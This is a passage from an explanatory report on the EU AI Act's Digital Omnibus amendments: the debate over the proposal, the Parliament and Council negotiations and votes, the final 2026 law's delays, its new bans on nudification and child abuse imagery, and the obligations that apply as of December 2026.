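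Some of the changes fit the Commission's description, including a single application for organisations that want to become official product checkers, a list of codes for the systems they may check, and a correction to aviation law. Others go further and would give many more companies a legal basis for processing sensitive data, exempt more products from the high-risk rules and move powers from national regulators to Brussels. The Commission wrote that it had not changed which systems the Act regulates or what it requires of them. That is broadly true of the wording, but a later cut-off changes which products ever have to meet the requirements.

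An assessment might have explained when companies would need the sensitive-data provision. The EDPB and EDPS found no specific guidance or examples of this in either the proposal or the staff document, and asked the legislators to add some. The August 2026 deadline would have been a better excuse than the Commission's stated reason for not assessing the delay, but it could not have justified skipping an assessment of the other changes.

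### American and Big Tech influence

Several critics saw the package as a concession to the United States or its technology companies. The day before its publication, Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, wrote that "no one is fooled over the transatlantic origin of these attempts", according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (Mukherjee and Meijer, Reuters, 2025) described the package as partly an attempt to "head off criticism from Big Tech". EDRi wrote that industry had enjoyed "privileged access" to decision-makers, but its statement cited no meetings or documents.

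noyb was more careful about causes, although its language about the GDPR changes was fierce. It wrote that the source of the pressure was "unclear". It mentioned reporting by Politico that Virkkunen had told US businesses in meetings that the EU would become more "business-friendly", and reports that the Trump administration was using the threat of tariffs. The only government for which it claimed "paper proof" was Germany's, which had asked for limits on people's right to see the data companies hold about them. That evidence concerns the GDPR proposal, not the AI one.

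BEUC cited a January 2026 article by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, on how closely the package matched Big Tech's demands. Such a match shows that the companies got what they wanted, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the outcome when others wanted the same thing, as many did with the AI delay. Alphabet and Meta had asked for a delay, but so had Airbus, Mistral and the Polish and Czech governments. The European AI Forum, which speaks for AI companies in Europe, welcomed both the delay and lighter registration as long-standing demands of the German AI association.

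CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but complained to Euronews that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold for models with systemic risk. It also wanted changes to how the Act's copyright rules apply outside the EU.

BEUC's charge that Big Tech would be almost the only winner is therefore hard to support for the AI proposal. Big Tech companies are too large to qualify for the small mid-cap relief, and the delay would help any provider. Large platforms would gain most from having the AI Office as their single supervisor, but BEUC supported a stronger office. American pressure may still have influenced the Commission's timing or mood, but the public record better supports a simpler explanation for the delay, which is that companies on both sides of the Atlantic and several European governments had openly asked for it.

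## What Parliament and the Council changed, and what applies now

Parliament and the Council agreed quickly on a delay, but nearly missed the August 2026 deadline because they disagreed about AI built into products such as medical devices and machines.

### The negotiations

EU governments agreed on the Council's position on 13 March. They kept most of the proposal but fixed the start dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, the latest dates the Commission had suggested. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, they also restored the registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk and the "strictly necessary" test for using sensitive data, both of which the data protection authorities had asked for.

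Governments also added a ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal in late 2025 over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which could "nudify" people in photos. MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) reports that governments still had to write in a last-minute exception that would let police generate synthetic abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks.

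Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It chose the same start dates and a similar ban, but wanted existing AI systems to meet the marking duty by 2 November 2026. It also wanted lighter AI Act duties for products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies would still have to help their staff learn about AI.

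The two sides then met in trilogues, the talks in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate one text. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the last scheduled session failed on 28 April after 12 hours. Parliament wanted AI in regulated products to fall mainly under the law for each product, so that manufacturers would not face two sets of rules. Neither the Council nor the Commission supported this, according to Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* explains that the Council shared civil society's fear that product laws do not adequately address the risks of AI. Table.Media reported that the details of the new ban were also in dispute.

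Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who led the negotiations for Parliament together with the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari, had doubts about his own side's demand to move AI rules into product laws, warning that it could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 organisations had written to Parliament in mid-April with similar concerns about medical AI, AI in schools and biometric identification. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the work on AI standards at CEN and CENELEC, wrote that structural changes to the high-risk rules would "invalidate some of the foundations" of several years' work. If he was right, Parliament's demand could have held up the standards whose lateness had justified the delay.

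Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May, after another nine hours of talks. Under it, only machinery would leave the Act's direct scope. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) attributes this change to lobbying by Germany, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML, and reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz pushed for it personally. The wiki is a weak source and dates the start of the talks a day late, but machinery firms had openly asked for the change.

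### The vote in Parliament

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The three groups to the right of the European People's Party accounted for 135 of the abstentions: 62 from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), 51 from Patriots for Europe and 22 from Europe of Sovereign Nations. The count comes from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

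These groups thought the law did too little. Piotr Müller, a Polish ECR member, had announced the day before that his group would abstain because the text did not go far enough in simplifying the rules or supporting AI development, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Patriots tried to have the deal rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, perhaps partly because Parliament had since given up most of its exemption for regulated products.

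Most of the opposition came from The Left, where 31 of the 41 members who voted were against the law. The Left and the Greens argued that the EU had not needed to reopen the AI Act and had "yielded to blackmail". But 35 of the 46 Greens who voted supported the law, and both groups welcomed the ban on nudification. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus: A Vote Less Consensus-Driven Than It Seems* (2026) reports that France was an exception, with 57 of its 73 voting members abstaining, including most of the French liberals and Socialists.

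The Council adopted the law on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

### How the law differs from the proposal

The table compares the Commission's proposal with the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Proposal | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Start for Annex III systems | 6 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
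| Start for Annex I systems | 12 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | No duty for companies | Companies must support their staff's AI literacy |
| Registration of systems judged not high-risk | Dropped | Kept, with less information |
| Marking duty for systems marketed before 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
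| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Where necessary | Only where strictly necessary |
| AI Office's enforcement powers | Left to a later Commission act | Set out in the law |
| Machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Under the EU's machinery law |
| New bans | None | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material |

The relief for small mid-caps survived, as did simplified quality management for smaller firms, though only for those without partner or linked companies.

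Companies now have the certainty about start dates that industry and civil society had asked for, but their duties will begin even if the standards are late again. In a recital, the legislators call on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time". Missing that target would not legally change the dates, and postponing them again would require another law.

Parliament and the Council did not adopt the data protection authorities' suggestion to keep the original date for some transparency duties. Until December 2027, therefore, the Act will not require an employer that uses software to rank job applicants to tell them so.

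The fixed dates also settle the cut-off for the existing-system exemption, which an early Commission decision could have brought forward under the proposal.

**AI literacy.** The 2024 text required companies to take measures to "ensure" a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as they could. They must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Doing nothing is still illegal, but a company that offers suitable training is unlikely to be in breach if some employees learn nothing from it.

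When providers register a system they judge not to be high-risk, they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. They still have to name the exemption they rely on, so a regulator can find the system in the database and ask for the full assessment. This meets the main objection to the proposal, but it does less to satisfy BEUC, which had wanted the public to see where providers used the exemption.

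**Sensitive data.** Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may now use sensitive data to correct bias, as the Commission wanted. They may do so only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The AI Office gets the supervisory role the Commission proposed, which now also covers systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. But national authorities still supervise AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, where these exceptions do not apply.

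The law lets the office demand documents, enter and seal business premises, order access to AI systems and impose fines. The office can also make a company's promises legally binding, or charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. If a national authority suspects a breach, it can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months, saying what it intends to do or why it declines. The data protection authorities had feared that national regulators would be powerless if the office did nothing. Those regulators now get an answer but cannot take over the case. The law provides for "adequate resources" for the office but sets no staffing level.

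### Two new bans

The first ban covers AI that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It does not cover cartoonish images or edits that expose nothing more than the original did, such as a change of background. The second ban covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law permits the activity, for example in police investigations or when testing a system's safeguards.

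Almost any image generator could in principle produce such material, so the law needs a way to separate nudification apps from ordinary tools. A provider may not market a system if either of these conditions holds:

1. Producing the material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

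Suppose users of a general photo editor discover that a certain wording makes it undress people in pictures. The company selling the editor can argue that it meets the test if the editor normally refuses such requests and the company fixes the flaw after learning of it, but not if the company ignores the reports. The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

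The operative text and the recitals set slightly different standards. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while a recital allows state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital's standard is more realistic because no filter stops every attempt, but regulators and courts will have to decide how much reduction is enough. The law requires them to consider what is reasonable for the particular system, including whether its developer released it as open source and so has less control over later use.

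Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone at home who makes a fake nude of a neighbour would fall under criminal or privacy law instead.

### AI in regulated products

**Machinery** moves from Section A of Annex I to Section B, the part of the list where the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly. For example, the EU's Machinery Regulation will set the duties of the maker of a factory robot that uses AI to stop when a worker comes near. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation that apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules on data, documentation, human oversight, quality management, logs and incident reports.

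The manufacturer gains a single rulebook, but it may contain much the same duties. How much work it saves will depend on what the Commission writes. If the Commission is late, machinery law will have no counterpart to the Act's high-risk requirements, which would weaken protection.

The law also narrows the term **safety component**, which decides whether AI in a regulated product can be high-risk. A component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that stops lift doors closing on a passenger would qualify, but AI that assigns lifts to floors to shorten waiting times would not. The legislators kept a second test, under which any component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. If a fault in the scheduling software could make a lift move with its doors open, the software would be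 a safety component. The change mainly helps makers of harmless convenience features, who had reason to worry about the old wording.

For the products left in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, Parliament obtained a mechanism for **limiting duplicate requirements** instead of a general exemption. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify where product law already protects people at least as well as a given AI Act requirement, and specify how far that requirement can be limited. The limits may not reduce overall protection. Parliament or the Council can block each decision within three months.

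This compromise is narrower than what Parliament wanted, because equivalence must be shown for each requirement. Manufacturers also will not learn until 2027 which duties they can drop. Separately, the Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the Act's risk and quality management into manufacturers' existing systems.

### Reactions to the law

Kokalari told Parliament that the EU was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and reducing red tape. McNamara stressed that the law preserved the Act's architecture. Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said businesses and citizens wanted "to be able to innovate and feel safe", and that the deal achieved both, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

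Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, believes the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and on this view they only gave Brussels more time.

The criticism is largely true for new Annex III systems. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2028 will face almost the same requirements as under the 2024 text. It is less true for machinery, or for small mid-caps, whose maximum fines fall permanently. The criticism also omits the existing-system exemption, which can turn a 16-month delay into permanent relief for a product that does not change.

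The law firm Linklaters reached a similar but milder judgement in May. Its *Omnibus agreement* calls the original simplifications modest and says the trilogue watered them down, but welcomes the delay and the machinery change. The legislators did restore at least part of the old rules on literacy, registration and sensitive data, but they went further than the Commission had proposed on machinery.

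Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics saw the May deal as Europe "caving in to Big Tech". Large technology companies benefit from the delay and the single supervisor, but the biggest structural concession went to machinery makers, and the new bans add duties for companies that offer image generators. The Ombudsman of Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026) presented the law as a way to cut unnecessary burdens while keeping the Act's commitment to fundamental rights.

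### The position in December 2026

The two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine for breaching them is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The extra time for the marking duty ran out on the same day, so all providers of generative AI must now make their output detectable as artificial, including those whose systems were on the market before August. Breaching that duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

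The original bans and the duties for general-purpose AI models still apply, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of those models since 2 August 2026. The other transparency duties, such as those for chatbots, took effect the same day. The softened AI literacy duty has applied to companies since 27 July. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

| Date | What follows |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national sandboxes, a year later than planned, and for the Commission's decisions on duplicate requirements |
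| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for Annex I systems; AI requirements under machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Commission must finish its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk before companies can use the extra time well. The 2024 Act required it to publish them by February 2026, but it was still consulting on classification in the summer and extended the deadline for comments to 23 July, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. A company unsure whether its product is high-risk needs to find out before any technical standard is useful to it.

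The rest of the Digital Omnibus has moved more slowly. Parliament was still working on the proposal to change the GDPR and other data laws when it approved the AI law in June, according to its press release on the vote. The changes that drew the strongest criticism in November 2025 were therefore not part of what became law in July.
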